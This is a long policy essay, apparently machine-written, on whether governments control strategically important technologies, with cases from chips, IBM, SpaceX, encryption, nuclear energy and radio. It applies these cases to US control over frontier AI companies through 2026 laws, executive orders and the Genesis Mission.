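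Even the companies that joined had different goals from the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to keep the technology away from the Soviet Union but share it among American defence contractors. The companies had put in about $300 million of their own money, and wanted to sell the technology commercially while keeping it from their competitors. Because the Pentagon could not force IBM to share technology it already owned, IBM combined the new technology with its own.

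Software followed a similar course. The defence department once required the general-purpose computers it bought to support COBOL, a programming language for business, and COBOL spread through the commercial world. In 1984 the department introduced another language, Ada, for use in all its systems and hoped commercial programmers would adopt it too, but few did. Mowery attributes this partly to the difficulty of fitting Ada into the huge amount of existing military software, but also sees it as a sign that the department had become less important to the industry.

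By 1987 the Pentagon was helping to fund American chipmakers, which were losing customers to Japanese competitors. Advisers argued that military orders alone could no longer sustain an American industry, so the government contributed about $100 million a year to Sematech, a research consortium of fourteen companies. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) identifies DARPA as the main source of that money. Chip companies had depended on military orders in the early 1960s, but by 1987 they sold mostly to civilians, and the armed forces depended on them.

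### IBM and the SAGE air-defence system

In the 1950s IBM built more than fifty large computers for SAGE, a network that tracked aircraft by radar and was meant to direct the defence against Soviet bombers. IBM earned roughly $500 million from SAGE that decade, and later used what it had learned to build an airline booking system. Federal money paid for 59% of the computer research at IBM and six other companies between 1949 and 1959.

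Government orders also helped IBM take commercial risks. When IBM was deciding whether to put its 650 computer into full production, it expected to sell 250, including 50 to the government. It eventually sold 1,800, mostly to businesses. By 1966 federal agencies had no more than 10% of the computers installed in the United States.

The air force could decide what SAGE should do, but it never controlled IBM, which had a large business selling punched-card machines to offices. IBM also avoided depending too much on the project. It turned down the job of writing the SAGE software because it could not see how it would employ some 2,000 programmers afterwards. The government had more power over IBM through antitrust law than through its purchases. A 1956 settlement made IBM license its patents cheaply to competitors, which no purchasing contract had done.

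### Palantir, In-Q-Tel and the army

In 1999 the CIA helped set up In-Q-Tel, a non-profit fund that invests in young companies whose products might be useful to intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel put about $2 million into Palantir, founded in 2003 to make software for searching and combining large collections of data. Peter Thiel, one of Palantir's founders, and his venture fund invested about $30 million. The CIA was Palantir's only customer for about three years, and its analysts were probably more valuable to the company than the agency's money, because they tested the software and told Palantir's engineers what to change.

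In 2016 Palantir sued the US Army, which was planning to commission a new version of its own intelligence system although Palantir already sold software that it said could do much of the work. A 1994 law tells agencies to buy commercial products where practicable. A judge ruled that the army had not properly considered whether such products would meet its needs, and an appeals court agreed in 2018. That year the army chose Palantir and Raytheon to compete for work worth up to $876 million.

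The CIA influenced Palantir's first product without gaining control of the company. When Palantir's shares began trading in 2020, special voting rules let its three founders keep just under half the votes even if they sold most of their shares. Palantir still depended on government customers, who supplied more than half of its revenue. The government came to depend on Palantir too, and the armed forces have since used its Maven system to help select targets.

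### SpaceX and NASA

In 2006 NASA agreed to pay SpaceX $278 million, later raised to $396 million, to help develop a rocket and capsule that would carry cargo to the International Space Station. NASA paid fixed amounts when SpaceX reached agreed milestones. SpaceX had to cover any cost overruns, but it owned the designs and could sell launches to anyone else. By late 2008, after three failed launches and one success, SpaceX had nearly run out of money. That December NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract for twelve cargo flights, and in 2014 NASA added a $2.6 billion contract for carrying astronauts.

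NASA got good value. SpaceX had spent about $300 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket, and NASA estimated in 2011 that the same work would have cost about $4 billion by NASA's usual methods, or $1.7 billion by more commercial ones.

NASA could probably have let SpaceX fail in 2008 without much harm to itself, but it later came to depend on the company. By 2025 SpaceX's Dragon capsule was the only American spacecraft taking crews to the space station. SpaceX depended much less on NASA's money. In June 2025 Musk estimated that NASA would provide $1.1 billion of the company's $15.5 billion revenue that year, or about 7%. Later that week, during a public quarrel with President Trump, he said that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, then withdrew the threat within hours.

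### Does defence research money usually produce more innovation?

IBM, Palantir and SpaceX are all famous successes, so they are weak evidence of what happens when the military funds an ordinary company. Statistical studies are better evidence, although they measure innovation and investment, not control.

Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, in *America, Jump-Started* (2023), studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which gave companies and universities more than 2,000 contracts worth over $500 million during the Second World War. They compared changes in patenting across counties and fields of technology according to the share of wartime patents that came from the office's contracts. The fields and places with more of this funding produced more patents after the war, and the difference lasted until at least the 1970s. High-technology employment and new companies increased there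 too. The office mostly chose organizations that were already capable, so some of them might have pulled ahead anyway, but Gross and Sampat checked for differences in earlier trends. The contracts had ended long before the 1970s, and their lasting effect probably came from skilled people and companies gathering in the same places rather than from continued government direction.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found that government research funding led companies, on average, to spend more of their own money on research, instead of just replacing money they would have spent anyway. Using data on industries in rich countries and on individual French companies, they estimated that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to an increase of about 5% to 6% in privately funded research. Because governments may give money to industries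 that are already growing, Moretti and colleagues used changes in defence research budgets that came largely from political and military events, such as the attacks of September 2001. Their results suggest that defence funding also helped companies to build up resources that the government did not pay for.

The effect seems to depend on how the military buys. In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje and colleagues studied a US Air Force programme that gives small companies research contracts. In its conventional competitions, the air force specified what it wanted. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the air force might need. Howell and colleagues compared companies that narrowly won a contract with companies that narrowly missed one, since the two groups should otherwise be similar.

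Winning an open competition raised a company's chance of getting venture capital within two years by about 5 percentage points, from an average of about 8%. It also raised the chance of a later military contract outside the small-business programme by around 7 percentage points. The conventional awards had no measurable benefit of either kind, but their winners were more likely to win further awards from the same programme. An air force that wants obedient suppliers may accept this, but the companies most willing to follow detailed instructions may have little to offer anyone else. The open competitions brought in companies with better prospects in civilian markets, which can more easily refuse a military order later.

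### Was the state the main risk-taker?

In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), Mazzucato argued that governments do much more than correct market failures. They make the early, uncertain investments that private investors avoid, and companies later collect most of the profits. Current Affairs' *Cheating At Monopoly* presents the argument through the smartphone, which relies on the internet, satellite positioning developed by the Pentagon, and displays that also had military funding. The US Army paid for almost all of the display research at Westinghouse. When Westinghouse closed the programme, its head asked IBM, Compaq, Xerox and 3M for support. None of them provided it, but the Pentagon's research agency later provided a contract.

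Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi replied in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that such cases don't show governments directing innovation. The Pentagon wanted better weapons and did not set out to create the smartphone. Companies and their customers found the civilian uses, and many government projects produced nothing comparable.

Fairchild's history supports the critics' case. Noyce disliked taking government money for research because he thought it weakened the incentive to do good work, and Fairchild itself paid for the process that made mass production of chips possible. In 1964 the company cut the price of some chips below what they cost to make, betting that higher sales would bring the cost down. By 1965 one of its chips sold for 99 cents. Slomovic quotes a 1977 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found almost no major semiconductor inventions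 had come directly from defence-funded projects.

Fairchild still sold to military customers. Its first sale, in 1958, was 100 transistors at $150 each to IBM for a bomber's navigation computer. The Apollo programme later bought Fairchild's chips in large numbers. Noyce could refuse research contracts partly because military and space customers would pay high prices for the finished product. The company took most of the technical risk, but the government reduced the risk that its products would not sell.

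Public money also contributed to the knowledge behind the transistor. Bell Labs built on wartime radar research, and according to Mowery, an army-funded group at Purdue University was perhaps six months behind Bell Labs. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing* calls wartime funding for electronics and materials research essential to the invention of semiconductors. That is probably too strong for the transistor itself, since AT&T had its own reasons to develop one and enough money to pay for it.

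Tilton's figures allow a rough estimate of how the chip industry would have grown without government orders. Private buyers spent about $7 million on chips in 1963 and 1964, enough to buy about 360,000 at average prices. The industry had made about 2.8 million by the end of 1964. With only the private orders, it would have had three fewer doublings of production experience, and the average price in 1964 would have been about $40 instead of $18.50. That is higher than the actual price in 1963 and would have put off some private buyers, so the delay would probably have been more than a year. How much more is unclear, because companies might have cut their prices sooner without a government customer willing to pay them.

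Other countries' experience is mixed. Japan built a large chip industry on calculators and other consumer goods with little military demand, although it began with American inventions. European governments, including Britain's, spent less than the United States on defence electronics and gave a larger share of the money to established suppliers and public laboratories. Europe's chip industries fell behind America's, but its markets were also smaller and its governments often protected weak companies.

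Mazzucato is right that the state took an early risk that most private customers refused, and that this mattered a great deal. But, as the critics rightly say, the state did not choose the winning invention, and civilian demand would probably have produced a chip industry eventually. The microprocessor, which puts the main parts of a computer on one chip, came from a Japanese calculator company's order to Intel, so by then the industry could make a major advance without a military customer.

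### Influence over a company with mostly civilian customers

A customer's power over a supplier depends partly on how much the supplier would lose by refusing an order. Suppose $300 million of a company's $30 billion revenue comes from the Pentagon. Losing the contract would cost it 1% of its revenue, so it could refuse a demand if complying might drive away even a few civilian customers. If $15 billion came from the Pentagon, refusing could bankrupt the company.

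A customer's influence also depends on how easily it can switch suppliers. In the 1960s the Pentagon protected itself by insisting on a second supplier, while in 2025 NASA had no American alternative to Dragon. A small customer with several good suppliers can bargain over the version it buys, but it usually can't decide what they sell to everyone else, as the Pentagon found when Intel refused to join its chip programme.

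Frontier AI companies, with their private funding and large civilian market, look more like the chipmakers of the 1980s than those of 1962. US government spending on AI contracts in 2024 was just over 1% of annual AI revenue as of early 2026. The years differ, and some of the contracts went to other companies, but the government was clearly not the main customer.

The Pentagon's 2027 budget request could change this, since it includes nearly as much for AI and joint command systems as all AI revenue at the early 2026 rate. If Congress approved the full amount and frontier AI companies received all of it within a year, they might depend on the government about as much as chipmakers did in 1966. But much of the money would probably go to equipment, data centres and ordinary defence contractors, and civilian revenue is still growing. The chip industry's experience suggests that even a very large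 order would give the government influence for only a few years, unless it used that time to write lasting rights into contracts or law.

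## What happened to earlier technologies of strategic value

The internet and the integrated circuit both ended up mostly in private hands, but two cases are too few to establish what usually happens. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) looked for a more general pattern among "strategic general purpose technologies", which have uses across the whole economy and also matter greatly for national security. Leung traced the American history of aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography (the science of secret codes), and used the pattern to predict the politics of AI.

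### Three actors and three phases

Leung's model has three actors. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's risks. Companies want profit. Researchers, meaning people in universities and non-profit institutions, want to do research and share it. What each actor can do depends on four factors, and their importance changes as the technology matures.

| | State | Companies | Researchers |
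|---|---|---|---|
| Research money | An advantage that shrinks | An advantage that grows | A constant limit, since they need other people's money |
| Ability to innovate | An advantage that shrinks | An advantage that grows | An advantage that shrinks |
| Laws and rules | An advantage that grows | A growing limit | A growing limit |
| Public concern | A growing limit | A growing limit | A constant advantage, since they can speak for the public |

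In the "emergence and promise" phase, researchers make the basic discoveries and the government pays, because the results are too uncertain for private investors. "Commercialisation and proliferation" begins when companies see a way to make money. Start-ups appear, costs fall, and other countries acquire the technology. The armed forces become more interested, often after someone has used it successfully in combat. In "consolidation and contestation", a few companies dominate the market and come into conflict with the state. This phase usually starts with a shock, such as an accident or misuse, that frightens the public and gives politicians a reason to act.

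As the technology matures, the state falls behind the companies in money and skill, so it depends more on their products. It also regulates them more strictly, which is easier now that there are particular products and companies to write laws about. The state never takes over the companies in the model, so the model supports a forecast of partial control rather than nationalization.

### How well the model fitted

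Leung made seven predictions about how relations between the state, companies and researchers change, and they held in 16 of 21 cases across the three technologies. Four held for all three: the state came to depend more on companies' products, it tried harder to stop companies from spreading them abroad, its own research funding mattered less, and company funding mattered more. The fifth, that the state would try harder to restrict researchers, held in biotechnology and cryptography but not in aerospace, where most researchers already worked for the state or its suppliers. The last two each held for one technology: companies faced a public backlash for selling to the state in cryptography, and researchers clashed with companies over ethics in biotechnology.

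The score is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Leung built the model partly from earlier scholarship and partly from intuition, then refined it using the same three histories, so those histories don't test it independently. Some of the successful predictions would also hold for almost any invention that became a large industry.

The cases that fit poorly are more informative. Aerospace fit worst, because the space race began as a military contest and most space companies, including SpaceX when Leung was writing, needed government contracts to survive. Biotechnology began in universities, with public money but little state direction. Companies took the lead after the Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms in 1980. Security became a central concern only after someone mailed letters containing anthrax in 2001, and Congress then restricted who could work with dangerous organisms.

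Leung concluded from these differences that it matters whether a technology began as a defence project, whether the industry needs the state as a customer, and whether its companies deal directly with the public. Leung classes AI as civilian in origin, and frontier AI companies sell mainly to civilians, many of them ordinary consumers. On this account, they should be harder for the state to direct than aerospace companies were.

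### The fight over encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all the serious work on it, and in the United States the National Security Agency (NSA) did most of that work. The agency protects American communications and reads foreign ones, so it had good reason to want strong encryption for itself and weak encryption for everyone else.

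Banks and other businesses needed encryption once they began sending data between computers. In 1977 the government adopted an IBM design as a national standard. IBM had wanted a 64-bit key and the NSA a 48-bit key, and they settled on 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possibilities. Critics suspected that the NSA could afford a machine to try them all. In 1998 a civil liberties group built such a machine for less than $250,000, and it found a key in 56 hours.

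The NSA lost its near-monopoly on knowledge of cryptography in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. British intelligence researchers had made similar discoveries a few years earlier but kept them secret. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography research at a conference might break the law on arms exports. Hellman went anyway and presented his students' papers himself to spare them the legal risk. The next year the government imposed secrecy orders on two encryption inventions, one of them by a university professor, and withdrew both after protests.

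The NSA then asked researchers to voluntarily submit their papers for review before publication. According to Leung, researchers were willing to cooperate, but the agency soon accepted that it could not stop publication, and in the 1980s it turned to commercial products.

The US government restricted encryption mainly through export law, which treated strong encryption as a munition. In the early 1990s, software companies could easily get export permission only for weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher decrypted a message encrypted with the weak version in eight days, using spare time on his institute's computers.

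The rules also failed to keep strong encryption inside the country. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported a weapon, then dropped the case. Supporters later printed the program's source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and scanned the pages in Europe.

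In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. The chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each keep half of a spare key to every chip. Police with legal authority could have the halves combined and listen in. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at Bell Labs, found a way to use the chip's encryption while making the spare key useless. Hardly anyone outside the government bought phones with the chip.

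The government was losing in court too. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued because he needed an arms licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled that computer code is speech protected by the constitution. An appeals court agreed in 1999, but later withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case. By then researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, so the export controls were losing American companies sales without making the country noticeably safer. In January 2000 the government gave in and allowed companies to export encryption of almost any strength after a single review.

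The NSA kept looking for other ways to read encrypted data. Leung cites a Reuters report that the agency paid the security company RSA $10 million to make a weak random number generator the default in its products, which could have let the NSA work out the encryption keys. In 2016 the FBI got a court order requiring Apple to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after an outside firm unlocked the phone.

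Leung judges that companies won both the argument over encryption exports and the later one over access to decrypted data. That seems right about the public rules, but many less visible companies cooperated with the government all along. In 2010, according to figures Leung cites, 1,931 companies were working on intelligence projects, and about 70% of the US intelligence budget went to private contractors. The government also delayed the spread of strong encryption by perhaps two decades, though it lost the power to decide who could have it.

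Satellites show that export controls can last longer. In 1999, the US Congress put commercial satellites under the strict rules for weapons, when politicians feared that satellite companies were helping China's missile programme. The industry objected, but most of those rules stayed in place for about 15 years. The government could keep track of a few large satellites, and it was the industry's most important customer. Encryption software is much easier to copy. A frontier AI model is more like a satellite while it stays in a guarded data centre, but it becomes more like encryption software once its weights are on the internet.

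### Atomic energy

The atomic bomb is the best American example of a state controlling a technology from the start, but private companies did much of the work. The army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 and hired the chemical company DuPont to design, build and operate the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. The project cost about $2 billion and had roughly 130,000 workers at its peak.

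DuPont did not want to take on Hanford because senators had accused it in the 1930s of profiteering from the First World War, and it knew little about nuclear physics. It agreed to work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, gave up any claim to patents, and left soon after the war, when General Electric took over the site. The contractors hired most of the workers and solved the engineering problems, but the government decided what to build, who could know about it and what to do with the result. The government had this control because it was paying for everything and nobody else had any use for the product.

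After the Second World War, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy in peacetime. The army supported a bill that would have let military officers run it and set harsh penalties for breaches of secrecy. Many Manhattan Project scientists lobbied against the bill, and Congress gave control to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead.

The commission still had extraordinary powers. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it owned all the country's fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the plants that could make it. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for making this material or for weapons. Information about these subjects was secret from the moment it was created, even if a private citizen had thought of it, until the commission released it. The act also stopped the United States from sharing its knowledge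 with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

Congress loosened the government's monopoly on nuclear technology in 1954. Britain and the Soviet Union were building nuclear power stations, and American politicians did not want to fall behind. They also wanted private companies to provide some of the money. That year's Atomic Energy Act let companies patent civilian inventions and own and run reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel until 1964.

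Companies were slow to take up the offer, mainly because one serious accident could have bankrupted them. In 1957 Congress limited their liability and promised up to $500 million of public money for victims, on top of private insurance. The government therefore had to subsidize companies to get them into an industry that it had barred them from by law until a few years earlier.

The US government has kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons for more than 80 years, largely because the weapons have no lawful private customers. Reactors had potential buyers, and the full state monopoly over them lasted only about 12 years.

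### Railways and telephones in the First World War

During the First World War, the US government took over private industries that were already operating. In December 1917, eight months after the country entered the war, President Wilson took control of the railways. Competing companies had sent so many loaded freight cars towards the eastern ports that they blocked the lines, while other regions ran short of empty cars.

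The government took over the decisions that mattered for the war and left the rest of the railroad business much as it was. The owners kept their property, and Congress promised them rent based on their average income over three earlier years. Most managers kept their jobs. But a new Railroad Administration decided which goods were shipped first, shared freight cars between companies and cut duplicate passenger trains.

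Congress had required from the beginning that the railways go back to their owners within 21 months of a peace treaty. William McAdoo, who ran them for Wilson, wanted to keep them for another five years, and the railway unions wanted permanent public ownership. Congress refused and returned them on 1 March 1920, after 26 months and losses of more than $1 billion. It also gave federal regulators more power over the companies' fares, mergers and new lines.

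The government took over the telephone and telegraph companies in August 1918, about three months before the war ended. The postmaster general, Albert Burleson, ran them, and he had long wanted the post office to own the telephones. He raised prices, which made the change unpopular, and telephone operators in New England went on strike. The companies got their networks back after a year. AT&T benefited from the takeover because it had agreed generous terms with the government and kept many of the higher prices.

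### How the navy helped to create RCA

Radio was mainly a private invention, and a British company, Marconi, ran most of the commercial stations in the United States through an American subsidiary. Ships depended on radio, so the navy had a strong interest in it. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the navy took over the commercial stations and shut down the amateur ones. It also promised to protect manufacturers against patent lawsuits. Rival companies held patents on different parts of the same equipment, so until then nobody could legally build the best possible radio.

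The navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress to make the government's control of radio permanent. Amateurs and radio companies opposed the plan, and Congress refused. General Electric was then about to sell Marconi the world's most powerful long-distance transmitters. This worried the navy, and in April 1919 two naval officers asked General Electric not to go ahead.

General Electric needed another customer, so in October 1919 it set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which bought Marconi's American business. Foreigners could own no more than 20% of RCA's shares, its directors had to be American citizens, and a naval officer could attend board meetings. AT&T and Westinghouse later joined and shared their patents. RCA was a private monopoly friendly to the navy, which had asked for a state monopoly.

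RCA is probably a better precedent for AI than the railways. The navy needed a secure American supplier, and it got one without buying any shares. But the navy had little say over what RCA did next. The company made its fortune from broadcasting to the public, which the naval officers had hardly considered, and in 1930 the Justice Department sued RCA and its main shareholders for restricting competition.

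### The cases compared

| Technology | Who developed it first | Who controlled it when its strategic value was plain | How long state control lasted | What ended state control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Government, with contractors and university scientists | Government | Since 1942 | It has not ended |
| Nuclear power | Government and its contractors | Government | Until 1954 for reactors and 1964 for fuel | Foreign competition and the wish for private investment |
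| Encryption | Intelligence agencies in secret; universities and IBM in public | Government, through secrecy and export rules | Until 2000 | Free copying, foreign products, lawsuits and business demand |
| Space technology | Government and its contractors | Government, as main customer and regulator | Since the 1950s, but weaker since the 1990s | Commercial customers have reduced it |
| Biotechnology | Universities, with public money | Companies, under safety and export rules | The state never took control | Does not apply |
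| Railways | Companies | Government | 26 months | The end of the war |
| Telephones | Companies | Government | 12 months | The end of the war and public dislike |
| Radio | Companies | Navy | About three years | Congress's refusal to extend it |
| Internet | Pentagon and universities | Companies | Until 1995 for the main network | Planned withdrawal, before its full value was plain |
| Integrated circuits | Companies | Companies | The state was only the main buyer, for about five years | Does not apply |

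The government took over working private industries only during a world war, and it gave them back within three years. It kept control longer when it had developed the technology itself and had few private competitors. Even then, its control weakened once there were civilian customers, except over nuclear weapons. AI was already a private industry with many civilian customers before most governments took much interest in it. Given this record, a lasting takeover in peacetime would be unusual.

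### The problem of choosing cases

Ten cases is a small sample, and it isn't random. People remember the Manhattan Project because it was dramatic. They are less likely to remember technologies such as machine tools, which the Pentagon needed but bought without taking control of them.

Suppose there have been 50 technologies of great strategic value and governments took over five of them, or 10%. If historians remember every takeover but only one in five of the other technologies, their list will have 14 cases, including the five takeovers, and the takeover rate will look like 36%.

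The choice of cases can mislead in other ways too. People can start with the case that suits their view, such as the atomic bomb if they expect a government takeover or the internet if they oppose one. Leung chose technologies that had grown into important industries, so the thesis can't show what happens when state control kills an industry early. All the cases in the table are American, and a list that included the Soviet Union would look very different. A technology's strategic value is also much easier to see now than it was for officials at the time.

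A fairer test would choose the technologies before looking at who ended up controlling them. From 1980 the Pentagon published a list of "militarily critical technologies", and a historian could check what happened to each one. Private companies probably made most of them under export controls, and continued to do so. If that is right, the table overstates how often the American state takes full control. But AI may be far more powerful than a typical technology on such a list, in which case the atomic bomb would be a more relevant precedent than the rarity of such cases suggests.

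### The Manhattan Project as a model for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes this recommendation as an example of how common the comparison has become. In another example, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

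The commission's plan was less like the original than its name implied. The commission proposed that the government give multi-year contracts to the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and give their supplies priority under the rules for urgent defence orders. It did not propose that the government own the companies or bring them together. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, had already argued that it was too late for any government to monopolize AI, because private companies have most of the people, intellectual property and money.

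The nearest thing to an official project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. The energy department leads it. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*), not to build AGI or control the companies that might.

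The Genesis Mission is also much smaller than its model, the Manhattan Project. In July 2026 the White House announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). At its peak the Manhattan Project took a share of the economy that would be worth about $100 billion a year today. Some of the $5 billion may not be new money for science. Kovac (2026) reported the same day, in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, denies reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. By November he had been asking Congress for more money for months (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

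The money goes to many small projects. The first call for applications offered $293 million, and the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, an average of about $1 million each. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by non-profit organizations. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to make nuclear plants cheaper to build and run. In October the department announced another $159 million for larger second-phase projects, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). That brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

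Companies lead few of the projects but supply much of what the researchers use. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. By October 2026, eleven partners had promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, the chipmaker AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. These contributions probably cost the companies less than their stated value, since computing credits are valued at the price the company normally charges.

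In 1943 DuPont worked in a government plant, with government money, on a product that only the government could have. In the Genesis Mission, government scientists use products that AI companies developed for other customers. The Department of Energy can decide which research to support and who may use its own laboratories and data, but it gets no power over which models OpenAI trains or releases. Genesis is therefore hardly evidence that a government takeover has begun.

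Gibbons finds some truth in comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons but argues that they are leading AI policy in the wrong direction. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of a frontier AI company can make a decision almost alone that might eventually harm millions of people. But the harm from AI comes later and less directly, when other people misuse a model that the company has released to the public, as nobody does with nuclear weapons. Gibbons concludes that the government needs time and room to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

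A programme meant to win a race would probably leave less time for that. A state project also wouldn't necessarily solve the problem of one person having too much power, because it could move the decision from a chief executive to a president.

### How the 2019 predictions have turned out

Leung correctly predicted that the US government would put more legal limits on AI companies, especially through export controls aimed at China. In October 2022 the government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules over the next two years. Leung also warned that such controls would work badly on software. In January 2025 the government issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced models, but it dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

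The trend has been less steady than the model implies. According to the model, a state worries more about the spread of a technology as it matures. But in December 2025 President Trump eased a security restriction, agreeing to let Nvidia sell one of its better chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

Leung's prediction that AI companies would divide over whether to work with the military has been less accurate. Leung thought that traditional contractors would sell to the Pentagon while a few famous consumer companies might refuse. By 2026 the famous companies were selling to it too, and the main dispute, between Anthropic and the Pentagon, was about the terms.

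Leung expected AI researchers to lose political influence as more people trained in AI, companies concentrated on products, and the state restricted what researchers could publish and where they could work. This forecast was surprising because employee protests had helped push Google out of a Pentagon drone project in 2018, and many people thought AI experts were scarce enough to tell their employers what to do.

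Whether this has happened depends on who counts as a researcher. The model's definition includes only people outside companies, whose position has clearly weakened, since few universities can afford to train a leading AI system. But the forecast relies heavily on examples of protests by company employees, whom that definition excludes.

Company researchers have kept much of their power over their employers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to join, so the shortage of talent had not eased as Leung expected, at least for top researchers.

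Researchers' influence over military work looks weaker. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, which it had made after the 2018 protests. Researchers seem to have the most power when they want the same thing as their company's investors, as in Altman's case. This partly supports the forecast, because the question in 2019 was whether researchers could stop a company from doing something profitable.

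Researchers can also influence governments directly, as the atomic scientists did in 1946. In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and that November the British government held an international summit on AI safety. But the atomic scientists were asking Congress to choose between two forms of state control, while AI researchers who want strict limits have to persuade governments to impose control at all, usually against the wishes of some of the richest companies in the world.

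## Laws, reviews and shareholdings: how the US government could take control

The US government can take decisions away from an AI company without buying shares in it. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. Other laws could give officials early access to a model or priority use of a company's computers. Taking ownership of the company would be much harder because it would require both a law and a great deal of money.

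### State laws on reporting

The mildest rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. A similar New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has gone a little further. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), its law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

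These laws give the public and state officials more information, but companies still decide what to train and release. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Fines under the enacted laws are also small. New York can fine companies at most $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the law covers.

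The states may lose even these powers. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order meant to protect AI companies from varying state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* calls costly. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override all three.

### Early access under the order of 2 June

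Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a federal review of models before release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, explains how it is supposed to work. Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. After that, the model goes first to "trusted partners" whom the company and the government choose together.

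The order deals mainly with who sees a model before release, and a company can refuse to share it. The order expressly rules out requiring a licence to develop or release a model. But Levi and colleagues warn that a company that refuses may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner itself.

Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier draft on 21 May, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. It's unclear how much stronger that draft was. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that it was also voluntary, and that some people in the industry had expected a review of more than 30 days. It also quoted Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who welcomed the voluntary approach but feared that the government could use the NSA director's wide discretion against companies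 it was quarrelling with, such as Anthropic.

On the same day, OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In a commentary, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the plan would make testing before release compulsory but would not let the testers block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, would do the testing. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. An understaffed agency would therefore lose its influence under OpenAI's plan, whereas it would delay the companies under a system of prior approval like the one for medicines.

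### The Super Intelligence Force

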